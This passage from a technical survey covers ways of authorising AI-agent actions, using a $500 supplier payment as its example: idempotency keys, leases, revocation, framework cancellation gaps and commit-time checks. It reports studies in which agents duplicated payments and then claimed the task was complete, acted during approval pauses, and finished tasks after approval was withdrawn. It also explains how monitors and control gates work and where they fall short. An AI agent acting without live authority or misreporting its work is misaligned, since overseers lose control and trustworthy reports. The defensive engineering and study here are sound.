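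Other systems have use budgets. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) includes a "multiplicity" field in each grant, which can be one, a larger number or unlimited. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment*, part of a specification for purchases by agents, has an allowance with a maximum amount, a merchant, an expiry time and a "one_time" setting.

### From issued to committed

CapLease gives each permitted use a slot, which moves through three states:

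Issued → Prepared → Committed

A slot starts as Issued. Before sending the payment, the executor (the component that makes the call, here the broker) must change the slot to Prepared. After the provider returns a receipt, the ledger checks it and changes the slot to Committed.

CapLease changes the slot's state from Issued to Prepared with a compare-and-swap, an indivisible operation that makes the change only if the state is still Issued. If two workers try to use the slot at once, the first succeeds and the second fails. If each worker read the state and updated it in separate steps, both could read Issued before either wrote Prepared, and both would pay. The manager can also withdraw the authorisation while the slot is Issued, and the ledger orders competing withdrawals and preparations.

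Preparation also creates an idempotency key, a string that lets the provider recognise a repeat of the same request:

*k* = *H*(*ν* ‖ *j* ‖ tool),

where *H* is a hash function, *ν* identifies the ledger record, *j* identifies the slot and ‖ joins the values. None of these changes when the agent asks again, so every retry carries the same *k*.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how a large payment company does this. Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result when the key arrives again. If the new request has different parameters, Stripe returns an error. The broker can therefore resend the Harlow payment with the same key and receive the reply it missed.

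### When the process crashes

The ledger and the payment provider can't normally update their records in one shared transaction, so a crash can leave the ledger out of date.

| When the process crashes | State in the ledger | What happens on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | An executor prepares the slot and pays as usual |
| After preparation, before the payment | Prepared | The executor sends the request with *k*, and the provider pays |
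| After the payment, before the ledger records the receipt | Prepared | The executor sends the request with *k*, and the provider returns the earlier result |

The ledger shows Prepared whether or not the provider has paid. CapLease doesn't have to determine which, because resending with *k* results in one payment either way.

Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 schedules covering 12 failure points. With a service that honoured *k*, no spent authorisation became usable again and no effect happened twice. When the service ignored *k*, a crash between the effect and its receipt produced duplicates.

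### What limits the number of payments

For any run of the system, let *N*₍issue₎ be the number of slots the ledger makes available for an authorisation, *N*₍admit₎ the number that executors prepare, and *N*₍effect₎ the number of payments that take place. Xu and colleagues argue that

*N*₍effect₎ ≤ *N*₍admit₎ ≤ *N*₍issue₎ ≤ *b*.

The number of issued slots stays within the budget because the ledger keeps one record for each pair of action and confirmation. This requires each confirmation to keep the same identifier when it is resent. If a phone resends the manager's answer after a network fault and the system treats it as a second confirmation, the ledger will create a second record. The system must also recognise the same action when the agent writes it differently.

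To test that recognition, Xu and colleagues used 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match from 13.9% (about 45 pairs) to 0.9% (three pairs). If the system missed a match, it would treat the repeated Harlow payment as a new action that needed its own confirmation, which a manager who didn't know about the first payment might give. The system never matched calls with different effects, but with only 324 such pairs tested, the true error rate could still be nearly 1%.

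Executors can't prepare more slots than the ledger issued, as long as the ledger handles competing updates as if they happened one at a time and never returns to an earlier state. Restoring the ledger from yesterday's backup, for example, could change a Committed slot back to Issued. The ledger must also be able to authenticate the executors.

Payments can't outnumber admissions if the provider carries out at most one payment for each *k*. This also assumes complete mediation.

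The bound covers only actions that the system classifies as needing authorisation. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe actions went through in 9,302 of 9,584 test cases.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions. They tested each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and repeated each combination three times, for 10,152 trajectories. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 of them (39.8%).

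| What the agent encountered | Trajectories with an equivalent repeated call |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rate was between 36% and 44% for each model family. These aren't rates for everyday work, because the researchers made every outcome uncertain. A repeated call also isn't always a mistake, since the agent ought to try again if the first payment failed.

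Results differed much more between control systems than between models. A system that tracked only individual tokens rejected every attempt to reuse an old token, but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated calls, so the action could run again. CapLease issued no new authorisations for these calls and allowed no duplicate effects. It still allowed the first legitimate action every time. In a separate test with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, agents could use their full budget but never exceed it.

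Xu and colleagues also report that SUDP blocked reuse of a grant but allowed a fresh grant for every repeated call. In their test, one confirmation was enough for both grants. In Yu and colleagues' design, however, each new grant needs a new signature from the user. The manager would therefore see a second request for the Harlow payment and could refuse it, but only if they knew or suspected that the first payment had gone through.

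Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services over 25,930 episodes and found that the rate of duplicate actions depended on the kind of fault. When a reply was lost but the agent could check whether the action had happened, six leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. They had been told to do everything exactly once, and usually checked before retrying. When the first request was still in transit, they found no sign of it and duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%. The agent sees no error in that case, so the broker must include a key with the first attempt as well as with any retry.

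In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The agent's report would rarely reveal a second payment to Harlow, so a company needs to check the provider's records.

### Why an ordinary ledger does equally well

CapLease gives the executor a signed document containing the action, budget, expiry and other limits. Xu and colleagues compared it with a simpler design, Server Ledger, which keeps those details on the server and gives the executor only an authenticated reference to them. For each of the 282 actions, they tried to obtain a fresh authorisation, send eight competing requests, use a stolen authorisation, retry after a crash and reuse a confirmation. Neither design failed any of these tests.

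This is expected because both designs use the same records and state changes. As with AgentCap's signed tokens, only a stored record can show whether an authorisation has already been used. The signed document is useful when separate components need to inspect the limits, but a company with one central payment broker could use an ordinary transactional database. CapLease's steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, so speed is no reason to avoid it.

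The ledger should also choose the idempotency key, because models don't always use the right one when they retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint creates a similar risk. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a restored agent can generate a new reference number for a payment it has already made.

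### What the provider must promise

Including a key doesn't help if the provider ignores it. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a standard way to send these keys on the web, but their proposal is still a draft. They warn that a client can't assume a server will honour a key unless the client already knows the server's rules.

Those rules may limit when and where a key works. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the older version of its interface may delete keys after 24 hours, and reusing a deleted key can start a new payment. The newer version has a 30-day window. At Cash App, keys apply only within one region, so retrying a payment in another region creates a second payment.

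CapLease's bound on effects therefore lasts only as long as the provider stores *k*. If the process crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday, the slot is still Prepared, but resending the Harlow payment through Stripe's older interface could pay twice. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and check its records to find out what happened. It gives similar advice about server errors, because a payment may have gone through even when the saved reply is an error.

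### When the provider takes no keys

Without keys, neither CapLease nor Server Ledger can guarantee exactly one payment. If a slot is Prepared, Harlow may already have been paid, or the request may never have arrived. Resending the request could therefore pay Harlow twice, but not resending it could leave Harlow unpaid.

Checking first helps, but Li proves that it can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a retry policy always completes the payment within time *T* when the original request has disappeared. Let *λ* be the delay before a completed payment shows up in the provider's records. Now suppose the original request is only slow, and takes effect at time *δ* after the timeout, where

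*δ* > *T* + *λ*.

Until it resends the request, the policy receives the same observations as it would if the request had been lost, so it resends and Harlow gets paid twice.

If the provider guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout, the broker can wait Δ + *λ* before checking. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy that assumed a limit of 120 seconds acted exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a limit of one hour did so in only 84%, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. With keys on every operation and software that attached them automatically, the rate was 94% and the average time was 1.5 minutes. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate.

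*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes checking before each retry as a fallback for services without keys, but acknowledges that this leaves a small window for duplicates. For an irreversible payment, it is safer to leave the slot Prepared and have the finance manager ask the provider whether the first request can still go through.

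## Leases, expiry and revocation

If the manager withdraws the approval while the Harlow payment is waiting, the agent might still use it. A lease limits this risk by ending authority at a set time unless somebody renews it. Revocation ends authority early, but by then caches, queues and other agents may hold copies of that authority or work that depends on it.

### Where leases come from

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases for workstations that keep local copies of files from one shared server. Without a lease, a workstation could go on reading its old copy after another had changed the file. A lease lasts for a fixed term, and if another workstation tries to change the file during that term, the server must either get the leaseholder's permission or delay the change.

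If the leaseholder crashes, the server waits only until the lease expires, whereas with an ordinary lock it might wait forever. Such failures therefore slow the system down but don't cause wrong answers, as long as the machines' clocks roughly agree. Gray and Cheriton found that short terms of about ten seconds worked well.

When a manager withdraws an agent's authority early, the system, like the file server, can either contact every component that might still accept the authority or wait for the lease to run out.

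### What a cached token costs

Suppose the purchasing agent has a token for paying any number of $500 invoices, and makes a payment every five seconds. A gateway checks with a central ledger that the token is still valid, and reuses each answer for 60 seconds. The manager withdraws the authority at 12:00:00. If the gateway last checked at 11:59:50, it will accept the token until 12:00:50. In that time, the agent can make ten more payments, worth a total of $5,000.

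More generally, let *L* be the token's lifetime, *C* the time for which the gateway reuses an answer, and *ε* the most that the gateway's clock can lag behind the issuer's. If the ledger records the withdrawal at once, the token remains usable for at most

min(*L* + *ε*, *C*).

The table compares three designs for the same agent, ignoring clock error.

| Design | Requests to the ledger per hour | Longest use after withdrawal | Payments possible in that time |
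|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup at every call | 720 | Only a call that has already passed its check | 1 |
| Answer reused for 60 seconds | 60 | 60 seconds | 12 ($6,000) |
| 15-minute lease with no other lookup | 4 | 15 minutes | 180 ($90,000) |

The length of a lease limits both how long an agent can use a permission after it is withdrawn and how long the agent can keep working while the ledger is down. An agent with a 15-minute lease may be able to keep working through a short outage, while one that needs a lookup at every call stops immediately. For payments, stopping is usually better, because an invoice can wait. For an agent that only reads documents, a longer lease may be worth the risk that it keeps reading after its permission is withdrawn.

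For a single payment, a one-use limit helps more than a short lease, because it limits the company's loss to $500 however long the token lasts.

### Events that should end a lease

A lease can have ten minutes left when the reason for it has gone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, consider agents that change engineering designs and run simulations of them. They define a lease as the least authority needed by one party for one task, object, action and period. They also require the system to narrow or revoke authority when the task, the risk or something the task depends on changes. For the Harlow payment, any of these events should end the lease:

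- The agent finishes with Harlow's invoice and starts on another supplier's.
- Harlow sends a corrected invoice, so the approved one is out of date.
- The bank reports fraud involving the account.
- The manager withdraws the approval.

In Wang and colleagues' design, the system first checks whether the object is still the version that the agent was authorised to change, then checks the token, and then checks whether the request is a duplicate. A live token therefore can't authorise payment of an outdated invoice. Renewing a lease also requires fresh checks, and the system doesn't extend a lease just because the job is still running.

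A running job need not stop when its lease expires. If a simulation takes six hours and its lease lasts four, the system can let it finish, isolate the results and decide under the current rules whether anyone may use them. This works because the results can be held until that decision is made. A payment can't be held for review after the money moves, so its lease must still be valid when the provider commits to paying.

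Wang and colleagues used prototypes to test selected cases of expiry and conflicting updates, but not every event that their design says should end authority. Their list of these events therefore rests mainly on their reasoning about what can go wrong.

### Portico's cycle of access

Portico, the monitor described in *Lingering Authority*, ends temporary access when the subtask that needed it is over. Before the agent starts, the operator writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the outset, what more it may request, which events end that extra access, and what it may never do.

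In the main example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. To edit the second file, it goes through four steps:

1. It requests access. The monitor looks for a rule in the contract that covers the request, and the agent can't add one.
2. The monitor grants access by creating handles for reading and editing the file. It also binds each handle to the current epoch, a counter that the system raises to make all authority issued under its earlier value invalid.
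3. The agent invokes its tools through the handles. The monitor checks that each handle is still live before the call runs.
4. The tests pass, and the monitor closes the grant. The handles disappear from the agent's list of tools, and the monitor refuses any later call that uses one.

The agent may still have the file's name after step 4, but the name gives it no access. The monitor also ignores any claim by the model to have finished or to need more time. A grant closes when the monitor's own test run succeeds, when the workflow software moves to another phase, or when an authenticated person revokes it. To regain access, the agent needs a new grant based on a new trusted event.

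*Lingering Authority* compares Portico with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never closed it. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In a separate test with old write handles, Portico blocked all six forbidden writes and the other version allowed all six.

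These results confirm that closing a grant works as designed. They also show that a system can give exactly the right access at the right time and still be unsafe later. The tests made the agent attempt misuse, so they don't measure how often it would misuse access that stayed open.

Closing access can prevent an agent from finishing its task. Across 42 combinations of task and model on real code repositories, Portico completed 31, while the version that kept access open completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new grant. For Harlow, closing the grant as soon as the first request went out would block the retry needed if the reply were lost. It would be better to close the grant when the provider's receipt arrives.

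Hiding unavailable actions from the model had no consistent benefit beyond refusing them. In one set of tests, agents made 67 forbidden requests when the monitor hid these actions and 84 when it showed them. In another set, they made 48 when the actions were hidden and 39 when they were shown. The monitor blocked all of these requests.

Portico handled one call at a time in the tests. If calls can overlap, a call may pass its check just before the grant closes and take effect just after. The system then has to put the call and the closing of the grant in order, or check the handle again immediately before the effect.

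### Why stopping the agent may not stop the payment

Suppose the agent has queued the Harlow payment for a separate worker to send. The manager then cancels the task, the agent's process exits, and an administrator revokes the agent's token. The worker can still pay Harlow, even though each of these steps succeeded. The table draws on *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026).

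| Step | What its success establishes | What may still cause a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the task | The system running the task accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way, subtasks, messages already sent |
| Ending the process | That one process has ended | Queued jobs, timers, and credentials held by other programs |
| Revoking the token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Tokens derived from it, cached approvals, requests that a service has already accepted |

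Cancellation is weak partly by design. MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) treat it as a request that the other system tries to carry out. Neither can guarantee that the remote work will stop, because it may already be impossible to stop.

### What agent frameworks do when told to stop

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first tests used small scripted workflows with no language model. In every framework, at least one kind of tool could still produce its effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread that cancellation did not interrupt.

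Pausing for approval had a similar gap. Five of the six frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held only the branch that had asked, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. A payment could therefore go out while the manager was still deciding, and a refusal would come too late to stop it.

Khan then tested four models on three tasks that tended to trigger the problem, and recorded whether each model requested a consequential action in the same turn as other calls. If it did, a LangGraph workflow ran that action alongside a branch waiting for approval.

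| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The action went ahead every time a model grouped its calls this way. The workflow made that almost inevitable, so the differences in the table reflect how often each model grouped its calls.

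They do so less often in more ordinary work. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks that Khan did not write, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made consequential calls one at a time. Claude never made two consequential calls together, while GPT-4o did so in 9 of the 52 batches that contained a consequential call.

This habit depends on the task. Khan also wrote five tasks that each needed two separate consequential actions, such as deploying software and telling people about it. GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are not rare, since 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks require at least two changes to records. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. But if a company relies on its model to make calls one at a time, changing the model or the task could remove that protection.

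### Khan's repair at the tool boundary

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program between the framework and its tools. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the identifiers of the run and the action, and it proceeds only if SoundGate releases the action. SoundGate applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that somebody has rejected.
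- It never releases the same action twice in one run.
- It refuses every further action from a cancelled run.

A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but when it tries to pay Harlow, SoundGate finds the thread's run on the list of cancelled runs and refuses the payment. Other branches can continue to read and calculate while one action waits. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond per write in the τ-bench tests.

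To force tools to use SoundGate, Khan also tested Linux kernel rules that block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. With these rules, a tool that a developer forgets to connect to SoundGate fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed.

The rule about cancelled runs also depends on the run's identifier. If the agent hands the Harlow payment to another service, and that service submits it as part of a new run, cancelling the original run won't block the payment. To block it, the monitor needs a record of where the authority for the payment came from.

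### Which delegated authority should survive

Blocking everything the agent ever delegated would be too broad. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its manager's authority. If the agent's permission came only through the manager, the export must not run. If the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, the export may go ahead.

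Before the revocation, the same agents can hold the same permissions in both cases. To distinguish the cases, a monitor must record the grants that those permissions depend on, as well as the permissions themselves.

Choi and colleagues prove that many such cases exist. Imagine an owner who authorises agent 1, who authorises agent 2, and so on to agent *N*. Everyone in the chain has access. Now add direct grants that skip links in the chain. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible skips, and none changes anybody's access today, but each can decide who keeps access when a link breaks. There are therefore at least

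2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

sets of grants that look the same now and can require different decisions later. For ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

In the version of the model where a revocation deletes only the grant it names, an exact record of grants for 1,000 agents and one permission takes about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. An ordinary database can hold this, but a short summary in an agent's memory may leave out the grant that matters.

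Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers, counting a pair only if the model got both cases right. With a short extract from the event log, the models got 0 to 2 pairs right. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16. The second result shows only that the models could follow a decision, which is all they need to do if a ledger makes the decision for them.

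### Showing that old authority can no longer act

Zhu and Wang combine these ideas in a procedure for withdrawing one original grant of authority, which they call a root, from everything that depends on it. The goal is root-scoped quiescence, which means that the old grant can cause no new effect at any registered sink and that the system has accounted for the effects the grant caused around the time of the withdrawal.

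Suppose the manager's approval of the Harlow payment belongs to epoch 4, and the manager withdraws it at noon:

1. At 12:00:00, the ledger raises the epoch to 5. Nobody can now issue or delegate authority under epoch 4. The ledger also fixes a list of the sinks and of the messages already sent under epoch 4. A worker that already has such a message can still try to pay.
2. At 12:00:03, the payment service installs a fence, a rule that refuses every later request under epoch 4. If the service accepted a payment at 12:00:02, it must produce a receipt for it. The service uses the order of events in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to match the ledger's.
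3. The system matches every message on the list with exactly one outcome: a service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Otherwise, the sender and the receiver could both report that they had nothing left to do while a message was travelling between them.
4. Work with independent authority continues. Each sink has its own fence, but a fence blocks only requests that rely on the old grant.

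The third step is a comparison of three sets of message identifiers. Let *T* be the list that the ledger fixed, *O* the messages that senders report having sent, and *B* the messages with a recorded outcome. The system requires

*O* = *T* = *B*.

For the fourth step, the system records every minimal set of grants that could authorise a piece of work. Let *A* be the manager's approval and *B*′ the finance director's. If either approval alone is enough, the record is {{*A*}, {*B*′}}. The payment can then continue after the manager withdraws approval only if the system switches it from *A* to *B*′ in one indivisible operation, without changing the payment. If the company requires both approvals, the record is {{*A*, *B*′}}, and withdrawing *A* ends the authority to pay.

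The procedure returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means every check has succeeded. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence of a remaining problem, such as an open job or an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. Neither of the last two results can change to "quiescent" without new evidence, however much time passes.

An answer of "quiescent" means only that the withdrawn approval can't cause another payment. Harlow may already have been paid. If the service accepted the payment at 12:00:02, the $500 is gone.

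Zhu and Wang built the procedure on a local ledger and tried 17 scenarios, all of which ended as they had specified. The most useful ones gave a worker a job and then tried to stop it in different ways:

| What the system did | Late actions that still took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Raised the epoch without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Raised the epoch and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

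The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded the ledger before the withdrawal. A separate program checked the records of all 17 scenarios and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered. These tests checked whether the software follows its rules. They involved no real payment provider, queue or outside agent, so they don't show how hard it would be to get the necessary evidence from one.

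Getting that evidence is the main practical obstacle. A service may offer no way to check a request's status, block old authority, enforce a deadline or confirm a final result. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can then reliably tell whether an old request might still take effect, because a service with a pending payment can look exactly like one without. If Harlow's payment has gone to such a service, the company can block new requests at its broker, but the status of the request already sent has to remain "indeterminate".

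## Checking authority at the moment the action takes effect

A broker can check an approval correctly and still send a payment that has lost its authority. Suppose the manager withdraws approval of the Harlow payment at noon:

1. At 11:59:59.9, the broker looks up the approval and finds it live.
2. At 12:00:00.0, the manager withdraws it.
3. At 12:00:00.1, the payment provider receives the broker's request and pays Harlow $500.

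To prevent this, the system has to check the approval and make the payment in one indivisible step, so that the approval cannot be withdrawn between the two.

### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In a classic example, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one, and the program writes to that other file instead.

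Language models lengthen the gap between checking and acting because they can take seconds to choose the next action. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 benchmark tasks that each need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, something could change between a call that read information and a later call that relied on it. The 56 are tasks where a failure was possible, whether or not one occurred. Merging pairs of tools into single operations cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

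*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in ten open-source web-browsing agents. For example, an agent may see a price within its budget and click "confirm" just after the page has updated to a higher one. The paper's defence records changes to the page while the model runs and checks for relevant ones immediately before the click. This shortens the gap between check and click from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't close it, because browsers give an outside program no way to freeze a page while it checks and clicks.

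### Toolkits that do not reread an approval

When a person has to approve an action, the gap can last for days. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how LangChain's toolkit pauses a call, waits for a decision and, if the decision is "approve", runs the call with its original arguments. The documented sequence has no step to check whether the approval or the facts behind it have changed. According to LangChain, a paused run in LangGraph waits indefinitely. The manager could therefore see Harlow's invoice on Monday and approve it on Friday, after Harlow has corrected it.

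A developer can also write a rule that decides which calls need approval. LangChain applies this rule again when the run resumes. If the rule no longer selects the call, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. Suppose the rule requires approval only for suppliers missing from the directory. If a colleague adds Harlow during the pause, the payment goes through even if the manager rejects it. The documentation warns that the rule must give the same result both times.

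OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, can also wait for confirmation before acting. Santos-Grueiro found that it executes every pending action once the user confirms, without rereading outside information. Some products check more, though each check covers only one kind of change. The OpenAI Agents SDK looks up the decision when the call runs and matches it to the call's arguments, and Claude Code rechecks where a file path leads when it opens the file.

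Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain with a service that stores tickets, which are records of work to be done. In 23 runs, the ticket or its approval changed while the agent was waiting for a decision. LangChain applied all 28 resulting writes, although none were still authorised. A more careful model would not have prevented this, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

In another test, all changes came from within the run. Each of the five models requested two writes to one ticket in the same message, and the approver accepted both for version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was out of date, but LangChain still applied the second write every time.

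### What commit-time authorisation requires

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorisation, requires at least one complete justification for the action at the moment it takes effect. For the Harlow payment, a justification would have five parts:

- **A live grant.** The manager's approval has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it.
- **Current premises.** The invoice is still the version that the manager approved.
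- **Finished dependencies.** Any step that must come first, such as a fraud check, is complete.
- **An exact match.** The approval covers the request that the provider will carry out, $500 to Harlow's account.
- **A permitted path.** The request comes from a run that may still act, not from a cancelled one.

Let *s* be the state of the system at the commit point, *c* the exact effect and *J* a justification. The rule can be written as

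Valid(*s*, *c*, *J*) = Whole(*J*) ∧ Live(*s*, *J*) ∧ Current(*s*, *J*) ∧ Ready(*s*, *J*) ∧ Match(*c*, *J*) ∧ Path(*s*, *J*).

Whole(*J*) means that *J* contains an authentic claim for every condition in the policy, that each claim comes from a party trusted to make it, and that all the claims belong to the same justification. The other terms correspond to the five parts above. If *C* is the set of justifications available for the payment, the payment may go ahead when

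∃*J* ∈ *C* such that Valid(*s*, *c*, *J*).

At least one justification must pass every check. Every policy requires a grant and an exact match, and the company decides which other conditions apply.

A grant can also lapse because the agent has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents that gain tools, store new instructions or switch models while an old grant is still open. In its design, each grant lists the kinds of change it can survive, and the monitor suspends it after any other change. Each grant also has a fixed ceiling, *B*. If the system proposes authority *P*, the agent receives only *P* ∩ *B*, so good performance can never give it more authority than the user originally allowed. Zhang and Zhang prove this limit under stated assumptions but don't test a working system.

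### Combining parts of two approvals

Whole(*J*) requires the claims to belong together so that a monitor can't combine parts of two invalid approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a ticket is now at version 8. Approval 3 is live but was for version 7. The approver has withdrawn approval 4, which was for version 8.

| Check | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No | Yes, using approval 3 |
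| Is the version current? | No | Yes | Yes, using approval 4 |
| Does it match the requested change? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combination passes every check, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. The monitor confirmed that each condition was met by some approval, when it needed to confirm that a single approval met all of them.

The same could happen to the Harlow payment. The manager approves the original invoice, Harlow sends a corrected one, and the finance director approves the corrected invoice but then changes their mind. A monitor could combine the manager's approval, which is still in force, with the director's claim that the corrected invoice is current.

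To prevent this, each claim must include the identifier of its own justification inside the signature. In a test with LangChain, Santos-Grueiro's monitor rejected a combined justification because the identifiers differed. Without that check, it allowed the write. This problem, called pooling, has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so there is no evidence of how often it happens in practice. The fix is small, though, at 88 lines of code across the test systems.

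### CommitGate's two checks

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, checks the payment twice. In the first check, before the request reaches the sink, it goes through the available justifications in order and selects the first that passes. If none passes, it refuses the payment and reports whether a required claim was missing or the claims were complete but invalid.

This first answer is provisional, because the manager could withdraw the approval before the action takes effect. The sink therefore repeats the selection and carries out the action in one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the relevant records, checking them and making the change before it releases the lock. Anyone trying to withdraw the approval has to wait until the lock is released.

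The sink should recheck all the justifications, not just the one that CommitGate selected. If the manager withdraws approval after the first check but the finance director has separately approved the same payment, the payment is still authorised, but a sink that checked only the manager's approval would refuse it.

Santos-Grueiro compared four designs on three small services, with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions for each design.

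| Design | Authorised actions completed | Unauthorised actions that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 | 12 |
| Fresh look at the resource before the write | 12 | 9 |
| Sink checks everything as it acts | 12 | 0 |
| CommitGate, then the same sink | 12 | 0 |

A sink that performs all the checks itself is therefore just as safe without CommitGate, though CommitGate can still refuse a bad request earlier and identify missing evidence. CommitGate is needed for safety when the sink can perform only some of the checks. In one test, Git could confirm in a single transaction that the grant was live and that the code had not changed, but CommitGate had to verify the signatures and match the approval to the effect.

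The exact match also depends on what the grant contains. In an earlier version of the three services, a grant named only an epoch, and both protected designs accepted grants that approvers had issued for other actions. Signing the whole effect into the grant stopped all six such attempts.

### When another service holds the approval

A sink can lock only its own records. If the company's approval service stores the manager's approval and another service makes the payment, the payment service can read the approval but can't stop it from changing a moment later.

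CommitGate handles this with a reservation, a single-use grant that expires. The approval service checks the manager's approval and issues a reservation for one exact effect on one version of the resource. The payment service then checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the payment in one indivisible step.

In 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services, Santos-Grueiro withdrew some approvals before the final check and others just after it.

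| Design | Approval withdrawn before the final check | Approval withdrawn after the final check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Sink checks only the ticket's version | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Client rechecks both services | Refused | Write goes through |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Checking the ticket's version didn't help, because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket. The reservation design refused the late withdrawals because they came before the approval service issued the reservation. Once it has issued one, a withdrawal no longer stops the payment. If a reservation lasts for *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the payment service can accept it for up to

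*τ* + 2*ε*

after issue. The error counts twice because the approval service's clock may be fast, which sets the expiry too late, while the payment service's clock is slow, which makes it notice the expiry late. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the limit is 10.2 seconds. If the manager withdraws approval one second after issue, the payment can still happen during the next 9.2 seconds.

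Shorter reservations reduce this delay but can expire before legitimate work finishes. When 16 workers changing different records shared one client program, almost none finished within a 100-millisecond reservation. When each worker had its own client program, about 96% did, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first change made their reservations out of date.

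CommitGate adds little delay. Its first check added at most 0.63 milliseconds on average compared with a simpler program that enforced the same rules, and the full process took about 50 milliseconds. Getting the necessary support from the sink is harder. If an outside payment provider doesn't accept reservations, there is a gap between the broker's last check and the payment.

### How agents respond to a change

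An agent that noticed the withdrawal might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 1,440 runs, with five models, 18 tasks and 16 conditions. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the circumstances the approval depended on still held. Partway through most runs, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those circumstances. In some runs the agent received no signal, while in others it received a notice or had a tool for checking the current status.

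The table shows how often agents completed the task without authority when nothing blocked them.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

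Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface blocked 107 of its 288 runs under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless security work. It blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's results are not directly comparable with those of the other models, which faced a harder or easier mix of tasks.

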